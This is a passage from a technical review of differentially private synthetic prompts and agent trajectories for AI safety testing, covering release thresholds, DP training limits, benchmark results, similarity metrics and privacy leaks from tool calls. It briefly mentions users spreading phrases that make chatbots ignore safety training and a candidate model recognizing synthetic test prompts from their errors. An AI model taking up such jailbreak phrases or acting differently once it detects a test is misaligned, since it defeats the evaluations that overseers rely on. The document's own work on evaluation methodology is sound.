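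The threshold depends on how strictly the developer defines the guarantee. A delta of $10^{-8}$, a safer choice for a million records, raises it to about 19. Vadhan's tutorial treats two logs as neighbors if one record is replaced, rather than removed. This makes the same epsilon a stricter guarantee, and the threshold in the tutorial's version of the method is about 30. At that threshold, the drug category would have only an even chance of release.

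Real conversations also aren't labeled by category. Thirty patients will phrase their questions in 30 ways, so a program has to give the questions the same label before it can count them together. If it splits them evenly among three labels, each label has a count of 10 and a 0.8% chance of release.

Urania, the system by Liu and colleagues for summarizing chatbot use, can find its keywords this way. A language model picks three to five keywords for each conversation, and a private selection step keeps the common ones. Because one conversation can now affect five counts, the noise has to be larger. With Laplace noise and a total epsilon of 1 for this step, the threshold would be about 75, too high for the drug category. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) addresses how to release as many items as possible when each user holds a set of them. In Urania, several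 thousand keywords survive the selection, and a language model then reduces them to about 200. That reduction could drop a rare medical term that had passed the threshold.

A developer who also trains a generator has to add the privacy loss from finding categories to the total. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) shows how to do this exactly for thresholds with Gaussian noise. Finding the categories adds the same privacy loss as the noise alone would, plus a small fixed probability of exposing a category that only one record contains.

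### Learning to write the prompts

A tester who knows that 30 people asked about a drug in pregnancy still doesn't know how they asked. The generator has to learn that from the conversations themselves, and DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise, makes this harder than counting.

A simple calculation shows how much harder. With batch size $B$ and $N$ records in total, an average batch contains $kB/N$ of the $k$ rare conversations. Suppose that each of their gradients has the maximum length $C$ and that all of them point in the same direction at every step. After $T$ steps, their contributions along that direction add up to $TCkB/N$. The noise along the same direction has standard deviation $\sigma C$ at each step, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Over $T$ steps this grows only to $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C$, because independent noise partly cancels. The signal-to-noise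 ratio is therefore

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{kB}{N}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} .$$

With the sampling rate and number of steps that Yu and colleagues used for chatbot instructions, each conversation has a 2.3% chance of being in a batch and training lasts 440 steps. Reaching epsilon = 1 then requires a noise multiplier of about 2.2. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.2 for one conversation and 6.5 for 30. It has to be small for a single conversation because an attacker who watched the training could otherwise detect that conversation.

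The ratio of 6.5 is a best case because it assumes that all 30 clipped gradients point in the same direction. Most of a conversation's gradient reflects its length, spelling, tone and general subject, which either differ among the 30 patients or are common to thousands of other users. Clipping shrinks the whole gradient, including the small part specific to this drug. If only a tenth of each clipped gradient lies along the shared direction, the ratio falls to 0.65 and the noise is larger than the signal. If the 30 gradients point in unrelated directions, they don't reinforce one another, and the ratio for each conversation is 0.2.

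A change with a high ratio stands out from the noise, but it may still be too small to affect what the generator writes, because the other 999,970 conversations change the same parameters. A DP-trained generator could therefore easily miss a category that the threshold method would find at the same epsilon. The definition of DP allows a category of 30 conversations to be found, so the training method is the likely obstacle.

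### When single examples matter

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued on theoretical grounds that one-off examples can matter a great deal in total. Losing one-off requests may therefore be harmful, even though each has almost no effect on a model's overall misbehavior rate.

Feldman considers a program that learns to classify examples, such as photographs of birds. Each class is a mixture of many subgroups, for instance one species photographed against the sky, and many subgroups appear only once in the training data. Some of these are common enough to appear again in new data, while others are so rare that they probably won't. There is no way to tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it came from, so the program has to memorize the labels of both kinds to do well on the more common subgroups.

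In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subgroup is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples then come from a subgroup with no other examples. A model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

DP prevents this kind of memorization. If ten labels are equally likely and the other data give no clue, a private classifier at epsilon = 1 can label a one-off example correctly at most 27% of the time, which is the 10% chance of guessing correctly multiplied by $e$. By group privacy, the limit rises to 74% for two examples. For three, it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts accuracy.

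Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Feldman describes a dataset in which one population supplies five-sixths of the examples and another supplies the rest, with equally varied subgroups in each. At an epsilon of about 1.8, privacy adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error for the large population and at least 3.5 for the small one.

These results concern classifier labels and apply to generated prompts only by analogy. If unpredictable one-off requests made up 17% of a log, and the candidate model failed on them more often than on common ones, a synthetic set without them would noticeably underestimate the model's misbehavior rate. The argument does not imply that a group of 30 similar conversations would disappear. It is also weaker when the generator starts from a large public model, which may already have learned much of what the rare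 examples would add.

It is uncertain how much real text resembles Feldman's model. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first work to check the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is still unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. Not memorizing could also hurt a model's performance more than Feldman calculated. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples helps a model handle inputs that combine rare features, such as a question about both dialysis and pregnancy.

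### Limits on whole synthetic datasets

A test set should be accurate for many categories at once, and this is harder than getting one right. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, list the smallest errors that DP permits when computing time is unlimited. Suppose a synthetic dataset has to match $n$ real records on a set $F$ of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conversation mentions dialysis. When there are far more possible records than real ones, as with text, and the number of questions is moderate, the largest error in any of the shares is of the order of

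$$\frac{\sqrt{|F|\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon} .$$

For 1,000 questions and a million conversations, this error is about 120 conversations, up to a constant factor. An error of that size could hide a category of 30 conversations. But the formula covers the worst possible set of questions, in which one conversation can affect many answers. If the categories don't overlap, noisy counts are far more accurate.

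Computing time is another limit. Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, prove that for records made up of yes-or-no attributes, no efficient DP algorithm can always produce synthetic records that match every two-way marginal to within some fixed error. A two-way marginal is the share of records with a particular pair of values, such as "mentions dialysis" and "mentions pregnancy". The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

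The proof uses a dataset of messages with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. Ullman and Vadhan encode each signed message so that a program can check it by looking at a few attributes at a time. Every real record passes these checks. Synthetic records with nearly the same marginals must pass most of them, so anyone can decode a valid signed message from one of the synthetic records. If that message is new, the algorithm has forged a signature, which the assumption rules out. The algorithm must therefore have copied a real record, which violates privacy.

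Releasing the marginals is easy, because there are only about $4d^2$ of them and the developer can add noise to each. Finding complete records that fit all the noisy marginals at once is hard. A developer can therefore sometimes release a table of noisy rates even when generating equally accurate synthetic data is infeasible.

The theorem is much less discouraging for chatbot prompts than it may sound, because it concerns data specially constructed from encoded signatures, not real conversations. *Privacy of synthetic data* (2021) avoids the obstacle by requiring accuracy only for typical data, and *Private sampling* (2021) describes another way to avoid it, by preserving most marginals instead of all. Ghazi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for questions that overlap in simple patterns, like the nested geographic areas in the US census. However, *Computational Hardness of Private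 Coreset* (2026) extends hardness results of this kind from discrete to continuous data.

Accuracy on most marginals may not satisfy a safety tester, because the combination of dialysis and pregnancy could be one the algorithm gets wrong. The theorem also doesn't address rare categories directly. A synthetic set with no questions about the drug would count as accurate, because it would be off by only 0.003 percentage points on that category. The theorem rules out an efficient generator guaranteed to match any log on every pair of attributes. A developer has to measure how well a particular generator does on particular logs.

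### Keeping outputs away from rare texts

Some researchers want a generator to leave out rare cases even where DP would permit them. Bao and colleagues call this requirement semantic support protection. It formalizes the rule, described earlier, that led them to discard groups that contained few texts.

The definition uses an embedding model $E$, which places texts with similar meanings close together. A text $v^*$ in the logs is infrequent if fewer than $t$ texts in the logs, counting itself, lie within distance $r$ of it. A DP generator satisfies semantic support protection if, for every infrequent text $v^*$,

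$$\Pr\big[\text{some synthetic text } \tilde v \text{ has } \lVert E(\tilde v) - E(v^*)\rVert \le r^*\big] \le \delta^* .$$

Here $r^*$ is the distance that synthetic texts should keep from the rare text, and $\delta^*$ is the permitted chance of failure. Bao and colleagues recommend setting $r^* = r$ and $\delta^* = 10^{-5}$.

DP alone doesn't provide semantic support protection, which would require the generator to avoid a question like the dialysis patient's even if a public model would have written it anyway. In tests at epsilon = 4, Bao and colleagues' method generated something close to an infrequent text with a probability of about $10^{-5}$ or less. The probability was sometimes orders of magnitude higher for Aug-PE, which selects a public model's texts by private voting.

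Group privacy gives almost no protection to 30 people together, so a differentially private release could reveal something they all know. For example, if 30 employees of one company asked a chatbot about the same secret merger, the name of the deal could pass the release threshold even though no single employee's conversation had much influence on the release.

The requirement conflicts with safety testing. Bao and colleagues recommend keeping $t$ negligible compared with the number of records, and they used 10 and 100 in tests on datasets of about a million records each. At $t = 100$, the 30 questions about the drug would be infrequent and the generator would have to avoid them, unless at least 70 other conversations were close to them in meaning. At $t = 10$, they could remain if the embedding model placed enough of them close together.

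For content that the public model would not write by itself, DP at epsilon = 1 already suppresses most categories with fewer than about 14 conversations. Setting $t = 100$ would also suppress categories with 14 to 100 conversations, which DP alone would let a tester see. The usual quality scores might not show this loss. Bao and colleagues calculate recall, the share of real texts with a synthetic text nearby, using only the frequent texts, so a generator can score perfectly without producing anything like the dialysis questions.

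## Experiments on what the synthetic text keeps and loses

Differential privacy allows a generator to reproduce something that 30 records share. In experiments, however, DP-trained generators have lost most of the facts shared by 200 records, even though their text still scored as similar to the original.

Older tests could hardly detect such a loss. Many of them train a model on synthetic film reviews and check whether it can tell positive reviews from negative ones, which current models can do without further training. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues showed this with the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which classified 94.2% of reviews correctly with only a prompt. Training on DP synthetic reviews at epsilon = 10 raised this to 95.9%, and training on the real reviews raised it to 97.0%. The prompt-only and real-data results differ by less than three points, so the test can barely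 distinguish a good generator from a useless one.

### Facts the model could not already know

In response, Liu and colleagues built ContinuousBench, a benchmark with two collections of about 200,000 texts each. One describes fictional creatures called Geminon, modeled on Pokémon, with invented names, types, weights and signature moves. The articles take several forms, such as encyclopedia entries and field journals, and each fact in the main test appears in about 200 of them. The other contains news articles published after Gemma's training data ends, and its main test uses only questions that at least 200 articles answer.

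The researchers fine-tune a generator on one of the collections and have it write a synthetic version. They then train a fresh copy of the same base model, the learner, on the synthetic text and ask it short factual questions. Both start from the same base model because a stronger generator could teach the learner things that never came from the private data.

The 4-billion-parameter learner answered 1.1% of the questions about the creatures correctly with no training and 96.4% after training on the real articles. Training on synthetic articles made without DP gave 92.5%. Synthetic articles made with DP lost nearly all the facts, and accuracy fell to 13.7% at epsilon = 100 and 3.86% at epsilon = 10. The paper's detailed results give lower figures for these settings, 3.8% and 2.9%, so it is unclear how much the larger epsilon helped.

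The learner still did best on each creature's classification, such as "Frost Geminon", probably because surface patterns make the classification easier to guess. It rarely learned exact values for individual creatures.

The facts could have been lost either when the generator learned from the real articles or when the learner trained on the synthetic ones. To find out which, Liu and colleagues skipped the synthetic text and trained the learner on the real articles with DP-SGD. It did about as badly, scoring 4.3% at epsilon = 100 and 2.5% at epsilon = 10. DP training therefore fails to store most of the facts, and a developer would gain little by releasing the generator instead of its prompts.

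Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is responsible, because it shrinks the gradients of surprising names and numbers the most. Raising epsilon from 10 to 100 allows much less noise, but it lowered the generator's loss on real articles about the creatures only from 1.51 to 1.41, compared with 0.91 without privacy. This fits their suspicion, since it suggests that something other than noise is limiting the generator.

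But clipping shrinks the whole gradient, so it reduces the influence of an article's style as much as that of its facts. The style may survive because all 200,000 articles reinforce it, while only 200 reinforce any one fact. Training with clipping but no noise would help distinguish between these explanations.

Private evolution, which uses votes computed from private records to select texts written by a public model, did no better than no training. Liu and colleagues tested it at epsilon = 10 with the 1-billion-parameter model. The learner answered 0.2% of the questions about the creatures, compared with 1.0% before training, and 9.2% of the news questions, compared with 9.6%. This is unsurprising, because the public model had never seen the facts. One of the resulting news articles contained the false claim that Taylor Swift was born in Swansea, Wales.

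### How many records a fact needs

In the news collection, the loss depends on the support count, the number of records that contain a fact. The researchers estimated this count by giving a language model one article at a time and counting the articles that led it to the right answer. They checked only articles that a search had found, so the true counts may be higher.

Liu and colleagues report cumulative results, for questions with at least 200 supporting articles, at least 400, and so on. Subtracting one group from the next gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter learner in separate ranges:

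| Supporting articles | Questions | No training | DP, epsilon = 10 | DP, epsilon = 100 | Synthetic, no privacy | Real articles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 27.7% | 43.0% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 13.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 12.8% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16.5% | 20.3% | 36.7% | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 94.4% | 88.9% |

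(The paper's main text gives lower DP scores for news, including 5.8% at epsilon = 10 for all questions with at least 200 articles. That would be worse than no training, and it conflicts with the detailed results used here.)

In the range of 200 to 399 articles, the learner at epsilon = 10 got 43 of 294 questions right, compared with 40 before any training. It improved somewhat above 400 articles, and Liu and colleagues say a visible gap starts at around 600. The last row has only 54 questions, so each is worth almost two percentage points, but the gap between DP and non-private text is far too large to be chance.

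At epsilon = 1, the threshold method in the previous section would almost certainly release a category with 20 conversations. DP-SGD at epsilon = 10, a much weaker privacy guarantee, needed several hundred articles before it conveyed a fact with any reliability. This supports the earlier conclusion that the training method is the main obstacle.

One-off details also disappear without privacy protection. For facts about the creatures that appear in a single article, accuracy was only 5.0% after training on the real articles and 2.1% after training on non-private synthetic ones.

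ContinuousBench also sets a stricter standard than a test set has to meet. A model has to see a fact many times in training before it can recall it, whereas a tester may need only one prompt that names the right drug. A generator could score close to zero on the benchmark and still produce a handful of prompts that mention the drug and expose the failure. The poor results of direct DP training suggest that the generator barely learned the facts, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

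### Why similarity scores miss the loss

The synthetic articles about the creatures looked much better on the MAUVE similarity score. The 4-billion-parameter generator scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at epsilon = 10, while two separate samples of real articles scored 0.87 against each other. Adding privacy lowered the score more on news, from 0.74 to 0.43.

MAUVE compares the shares of real and synthetic texts in each cluster of similar meaning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. If $P_i$ is the real share in cluster $i$ and $R_i$ is the share in a mixture of real and synthetic texts, the divergence is

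$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{R_i} .$$

Suppose the 30 dialysis questions among a million conversations had their own cluster, and the synthetic set contained none of them. In an equal mixture, $R_i$ would be half of $P_i$, so the missing cluster would contribute $0.00003 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.00002. MAUVE combines several such comparisons, but none of them would change noticeably. In practice, the questions would probably not enter the calculation at all, because Liu and colleagues computed their scores on samples of 1,000 texts, and a sample that size has only a 3% chance of including any of the 30.

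Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower values are better, has the same weakness. Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTextEval*, a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, describe how it compares the average embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the embeddings spread around that average:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{syn}} \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}} + \Sigma_{\text{syn}} - 2\,(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{syn}})^{1/2}\right).$$

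If a group that makes up a share $p$ of the texts disappears, the average moves by about $p$ times the group's distance from the average. For the dialysis questions, that is 0.003% of the distance. In the private evolution experiment, FID for the creature articles improved from 90 to 34 over ten rounds, even though the learner learned nothing from the final text.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and it is lower for more predictable text. It tests fluency, so a generator can score well without ever writing about a rare subject. A score below that of real text can be a bad sign, because it means the synthetic text is more predictable than what people write. In Bao and colleagues' tests on a collection of instructions, the real texts had a perplexity of 57 and the synthetic ones had 26 at epsilon = 16.

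Classification accuracy can also stay high when synthetic data loses rare cases. Ramesh and colleagues generated synthetic European court cases and trained a classifier on them to predict the country involved. At epsilon = 8, its accuracy on real cases was 95%, only four points lower than without privacy. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, fell from 0.96 to 0.54. The classifier probably did well on the countries with the most cases and failed on the others, because F1 is often averaged over categories with equal weight. Measured by FID, the synthetic collections made with and without privacy were both about as close to the original as a set of real cases was.

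### How many real prompts have a synthetic neighbor

Recall, the share of real prompts with a synthetic prompt nearby, is a more direct way to look for missing content. Bao and colleagues tested their method, Fre-E2T, on 1.5 million English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They count a synthetic prompt as nearby if it is within an embedding distance of 0.75, and call a prompt frequent if it has at least 100 neighbors within a distance of 0.5. About 70% of the LMSYS prompts are not frequent by this definition.

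The table gives recall for Fre-E2T without paraphrasing and for Aug-PE, the text version of private evolution. Bao and colleagues measured Aug-PE only on frequent prompts.

| Epsilon | Fre-E2T, frequent prompts | Fre-E2T, all prompts | Aug-PE, frequent prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| No privacy | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

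Since frequent prompts make up 30% of the total, these figures imply that Fre-E2T covered only a few percent of the infrequent ones. The method omits infrequent prompts by design, because it discards small groups of similar texts. Noise explains little of the gap, because recall over all prompts was no better without privacy than at epsilon = 16. In one run at epsilon = 8, only 424 groups remained to represent the 1.5 million prompts.

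Aug-PE has no rule against rare texts, so its recall over all prompts could be higher. But its recall on frequent prompts was almost the same at every privacy level, which suggests that the private votes contributed little. Bao and colleagues argue that vote counts identify popular candidates but give the public model no information about how to improve them. Much of the 80% may therefore consist of prompts that resemble what GPT-2, the public model, would have written without the votes. Running GPT-2 without votes would measure that share.

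Recall is also a lenient measure. Texts that Bao and colleagues took from their other collections were, on average, at a distance of 1.29 from the nearest frequent LMSYS prompt. A limit of 0.75 is stricter than that, but it still allows quite different questions to match. For example, a general question about medicines in pregnancy could count as covering the dialysis patient's question without mentioning dialysis.

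Results also depend heavily on the collection. Only 20% of Yelp reviews were infrequent, and Fre-E2T's recall over all reviews was 0.77 to 0.86. In the instruction collection, which covers many unrelated tasks, 90% of instructions were infrequent, and recall over all instructions was only 0.03 to 0.04. Restaurant reviews resemble one another far more than chatbot requests do, so the many studies that use Yelp probably overestimate how much of a chatbot log a generator would cover.

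### Shorter and more repetitive text

DP training changes how texts are written as well as what they are about. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five open models with up to 14 billion parameters on three collections: Reddit posts about mental health and suicide, interviews about how a person had died, and summaries of books. The Reddit posts resemble some of the conversations that matter most in safety tests.

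The real Reddit posts averaged 142 tokens. For the three models whose results the paper discusses in detail, the synthetic posts averaged 144 to 153 tokens without differential privacy and 62 to 84 at epsilon = 1. The interviews shrank more, from a real average of 180 tokens to between 31 and 105. The paper describes the smallest reduction as 77%, a figure that comes from dividing 145 by 82, but a drop from 145 tokens to 82 is a reduction of about 43%.

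The missing half of a message may be the part that matters for a safety test. For example, a user who describes a bad week and then mentions a stockpile of pills is a very different case from one who describes only the bad week.

The synthetic text was also more repetitive. Çano and Habernal measured the number of different word pairs as a share of all word pairs. For book summaries, this share fell from 0.43–0.45 without privacy to 0.31–0.34 at epsilon = 1.

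They used an automatic checker to score grammar as one minus the number of errors per token. For the Reddit posts, the score was 0.62 for real text, 0.54 to 0.59 for synthetic text without privacy, and 0.44 to 0.53 at epsilon = 1. The scale is crude, since real book summaries scored only 0.26, but the scores followed the same pattern in all three collections. Real users also make many mistakes, so errors in a synthetic prompt are not necessarily a flaw. But if they differ from the mistakes users make, a candidate model could use them to recognize a test.

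The problem is probably smaller for a large chatbot company than in these experiments. The collections had between 6,000 and about 14,000 training texts, which is around or below the size that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for DP fine-tuning, and an epsilon of 1 is stricter than most developers attempt with text. But some of the shortening remains with more data. Yue and colleagues also found that synthetic texts were shorter when they used 1.9 million reviews and an epsilon of 4.

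### Specialist subjects

DP may degrade medical and legal text more than general-purpose text. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) compared Yue and colleagues' DP-SGD method with Aug-PE on five collections of medical, financial and legal text. Two of the collections require permission to access, so the public model is less likely to have been trained on them.

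The researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. For sentences from cancer research, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 71.6 with real training data and 52.0 with synthetic data from a model fine-tuned without differential privacy. At epsilon = 4, it dropped to 15.5 for DP-SGD and 10.3 for Aug-PE. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 9.1.

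Another collection contained patients' posts about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. At epsilon = 4, classifiers trained on Aug-PE's posts scored 62.1, compared with 80.7 for real posts. Those trained on DP-SGD's posts scored 41.6, about the same as always guessing the most common label. Yet DP-SGD had the higher MAUVE score, 0.42 compared with 0.02 for Aug-PE, so a developer who chose between the methods by MAUVE would have picked the one whose posts were useless for this task.

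An example of the output shows how this can happen. One patient had written, "Almost no libido at all, Utterly useless." With the same label, the DP-SGD generator wrote, "I have had a few side effects." This has the right length and tone, but a tester could learn almost nothing from a candidate model's reply to it. Aug-PE produced a long list of specific symptoms that didn't sound like a social media post. (Both examples are from epsilon = 0.5, a very strict setting.)

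Sun and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar subject requires larger changes to the model, which clipping limits. Liu and colleagues explain the lost facts similarly. The small amount of data is probably another reason. The collection of patients' posts has only about 5,000 texts, and a collection of hospital discharge summaries has 620.

Having many narrow categories also makes the task harder. Çano and Habernal trained classifiers on synthetic book summaries to recognize 227 genres. The average F1 score was 0.22 to 0.30 without privacy and 0.02 to 0.03 at epsilon = 1. In contrast, classifiers recognized the cause of death from the interviews almost as well with privacy as without. In more than 95% of the interviews someone names the cause outright, so the classifier mostly needs to learn which word to look for.

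### Effects on minority groups

Well before researchers applied DP to chatbot logs, they raised the concern that it reduces accuracy more for small groups. Feldman predicted such an effect in 2019 for populations with many rare subgroups, using the calculation described in the previous section. Çano and Habernal cite two studies from 2024 in which DP training made language models more biased, in one case because the model became worse at distinguishing positive from negative examples of protected groups.

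Ramesh and colleagues trained classifiers on real and synthetic clinical notes to assign diagnosis codes, then compared error rates between groups of patients. The classifier trained on real notes was the fairest by race and the one trained on DP notes at epsilon = 8 was the least fair, but there was little difference by gender. Training on the DP notes also lowered the overall F1 score to 0.40, from 0.67 with real notes.

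These studies concern the accuracy of classifiers. The equivalent problem in a synthetic test set would be that requests from smaller groups, such as speakers of less common languages, become rarer or more generic, so testers would underestimate the failures those groups encounter. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues can show what happens to those speakers' requests, because both removed non-English prompts before they began.

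### How far this applies to dangerous prompts

The experiments above measure facts, coverage, style and usefulness for training. None of them compares the number of harmful prompts in the real and synthetic collections, so applying their results to safety testing requires some inference.

ContinuousBench probably underestimates how well synthetic text preserves requests about familiar dangers, because the base model can't answer the benchmark's questions from public text. The base model's training data already covers pipe bombs, for example, so the generator only has to learn from the logs how often people ask for help building one and how they phrase it. The experiments suggest that DP preserves broad subjects and style much better than new facts.

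The results apply more directly to dangers that arose after the public model's training. If users start sharing a new phrase that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training, the generator has to learn that phrase from the logs, as it would have to learn the name of a Geminon, and a few hundred uses might not be enough. The dialysis question falls between these cases because a public model can write about dialysis, pregnancy and the drug, but is unlikely to combine them in one prompt.

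Even if the generator can write dangerous prompts, it may write them at the wrong rate. Its training on public text might make bomb-making requests ten times as common in the synthetic set as in the logs, or a tenth as common. The estimated rate of any failure that depends on those requests would then be wrong by a similar factor.

Researchers could test this on LMSYS-Chat-1M without access to anyone's private logs. They would train a generator on the full collection, including the flagged conversations that Yu and colleagues removed, and run the same moderation tool on the real and synthetic prompts. They should compare narrow categories as well as totals, because OpenAI's tool flagged about 5% of the real conversations and a synthetic set could reach 5% with sexual role-play alone. For the rarest categories, someone should read the prompts.

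## Synthesizing agent trajectories with tool calls

A generator of test data for agents has to write more than prompts, because an agent works through tool calls (structured requests to outside programs) and may go wrong only after dozens of them. As of December 2026, no published method synthesizes whole trajectories of language-model agents under differential privacy. (Papers such as *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) use "trajectory" to mean a route that someone travels.) Researchers have tested some of the parts that such a method would need, mostly for other purposes.

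### What a trajectory contains

Suppose a pregnant dialysis patient has a scan on Wednesday. She asks an assistant to move that day's dialysis session to Thursday and to tell her manager she will be late. The agent makes four tool calls:

| Tool | Arguments | Result | What is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_appointment` | clinic: Northside Renal; day: Wednesday | appointment A-4471, 09:00 | Her illness, from the clinic's name |
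| `list_slots` | clinic: Northside Renal; day: Thursday | slot S-88, 07:30 | The day she wants |
| `move_appointment` | appointment: A-4471; slot: S-88 | confirmed | Where she will be on Thursday morning |
| `send_email` | to: her manager; text: late on Thursday because of dialysis | sent | Her workplace and her illness |

The tool and argument names are public, but nearly everything else is private. Even the appointment number could identify the user to anyone with access to the clinic's system. The last call also contains an error that a tester would want to catch. She asked the agent to say that she would be late, but it also told her manager the reason.

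Real trajectories are often much longer. Williams and colleagues report that a typical one can involve hundreds of tool calls, all from one user's task. As with a user's many conversations, protecting each call separately would leave the whole task almost unprotected, so the guarantee has to cover at least the whole trajectory. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes privacy accounting across a whole session as an open problem.

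Tool calls also have to follow a strict format. A missing bracket makes a call fail, whereas a prompt with a typo is still usable. In Amin and colleagues' best run, which used the sparse vector technique, 95.5% of the synthetic movie records were valid JSON. If each tool call independently had a 95.5% chance of being valid, about 40% of 20-call trajectories and 1% of 100-call trajectories would have no broken calls.

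The arguments of a tool call also have to match the results of earlier calls. If the generator writes A-4417 instead of A-4471 in the third call, the agent tries to move an appointment that doesn't exist. Adding noise to each value separately breaks these matches and can also weaken privacy. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) considers agents that send a user's private values to several services. If the same blood test result appears in 100 calls with fresh noise each time, an attacker can average the copies and reduce the noise to a tenth. The paper proposes adding noise to a value once and deriving all related values from the noisy one, which causes no further privacy loss.

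Finally, tool calls both depend on and change things outside the conversation, such as files and calendars, so any search after the third call has to find the appointment on Thursday.

### What tool calls reveal about users

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by releasing real tool calls without the surrounding conversations. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such calls would reveal about users.

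The synthesis began with 1,000 invented users whose overall makeup roughly matched official population statistics. Each had 17 attributes, including citizenship, religious belief and phone number. A language model planned one task per user in each of four areas: travel, health, shopping and career learning. An agent then carried out the tasks with real tools from 25 servers, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside programs. This produced 4,000 trajectories and 67,950 tool calls.

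Another language model read the tool calls from one task, without the conversation, and guessed all 17 attributes. It was right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when it saw no calls. Accuracy rose to 32.77% when it could link all four of a user's tasks. Three other attacking models scored 25.3% to 28.3% on single tasks.

These averages include four identifiers (name, phone number, email address and government number), which the attacker recovered in only 35 of 16,000 attempts. On the other 13 attributes, the published figures imply an accuracy of about 34%, compared with at most 24% for guessing.

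Most of the information came from the arguments:

| What the attacker saw | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 17.97% |
| Tool names, descriptions and order | 14.53% |
| The same, plus results | 24.54% |
| The same, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| Everything | 26.25% |

The attacker did slightly worse than guessing when given only the tools' names and order. This is encouraging for a design that learns the order of tools from the logs and invents the arguments. But the tools covered broad areas such as travel and shopping. The name of a tool that only dialysis clinics use would reveal the illness.

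Real logs could leak more or less than this. The language model that planned the tasks saw each user's full profile, which may have made the tasks unusually revealing. The model also kept personal identifiers out of the tasks, whereas a real agent often has to enter names and addresses in forms.

Because of these risks, researchers who publish agent logs tend to avoid using real users' data. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) collects failed runs by teams of agents. It uses only tasks from public benchmarks, and its creators inspected every trajectory by hand before releasing it. WildChat contains too little tool use to substitute for logs of real users working with agents.

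### Whether private generators can keep to a format

*Struct-Bench* (Wang, Reis and colleagues, 2025) tested DP generators on seven datasets of text with a fixed structure, none of which contains tool calls: chatbot conversations from the public collection ShareGPT, reviews of conference papers with the authors' replies, pairs of conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, water bottle reviews, census records, and two artificial collections, one of product reviews and one of questions about documents.

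For each dataset, the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that a program can check. The ShareGPT grammar requires user and chatbot messages to alternate, each with the right label in front. The main measure is the share of synthetic samples that follow the grammar. Other measures compare message lengths, how closely answers relate to their questions, and recall, the share of real samples with a synthetic sample nearby.

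The table gives some of the results for ShareGPT. The DP methods ran at epsilon = 4.

| Generator | Valid format | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned without privacy | 53% | 0.66 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP and told the format | 55% | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, private evolution | 57% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, private evolution | 86% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, told the format, no private data | 87% | 0.26 |

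Plain DP fine-tuning produced no valid sample in any of the seven datasets. The failure was due more to GPT-2 than to privacy, because fine-tuning also failed on six of the seven without any noise. Including the format in the model's instructions solved much of the problem, and it used no privacy budget because the format is public.

GPT-4o followed the format well, but the private data contributed little. Private evolution, which uses votes from private records to select a public model's texts, followed the format no better than GPT-4o did with instructions alone, and had lower recall. A method can also get the structure right and the content wrong, or the reverse. On the paper reviews, GPT-2 fine-tuned without differential privacy had the best recall of any method, 0.47, although none of its samples followed the grammar.

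The paper reviews were the hardest to format because each paper has several reviews, each with its own replies and comments. No method produced more than 19% valid samples. An agent trajectory with branching subtasks is probably closer in structure to these reviews than to a simple conversation.

Wang and colleagues then improved private evolution for ShareGPT, using Llama 3 8B. They had the model repair badly formatted samples. They also had it vary only the user's messages and write new replies to match. Together these changes raised the share of valid samples from below 60% to as much as 94%. But a valid repaired sample can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the repair put part of the chatbot's answer into the user's message.

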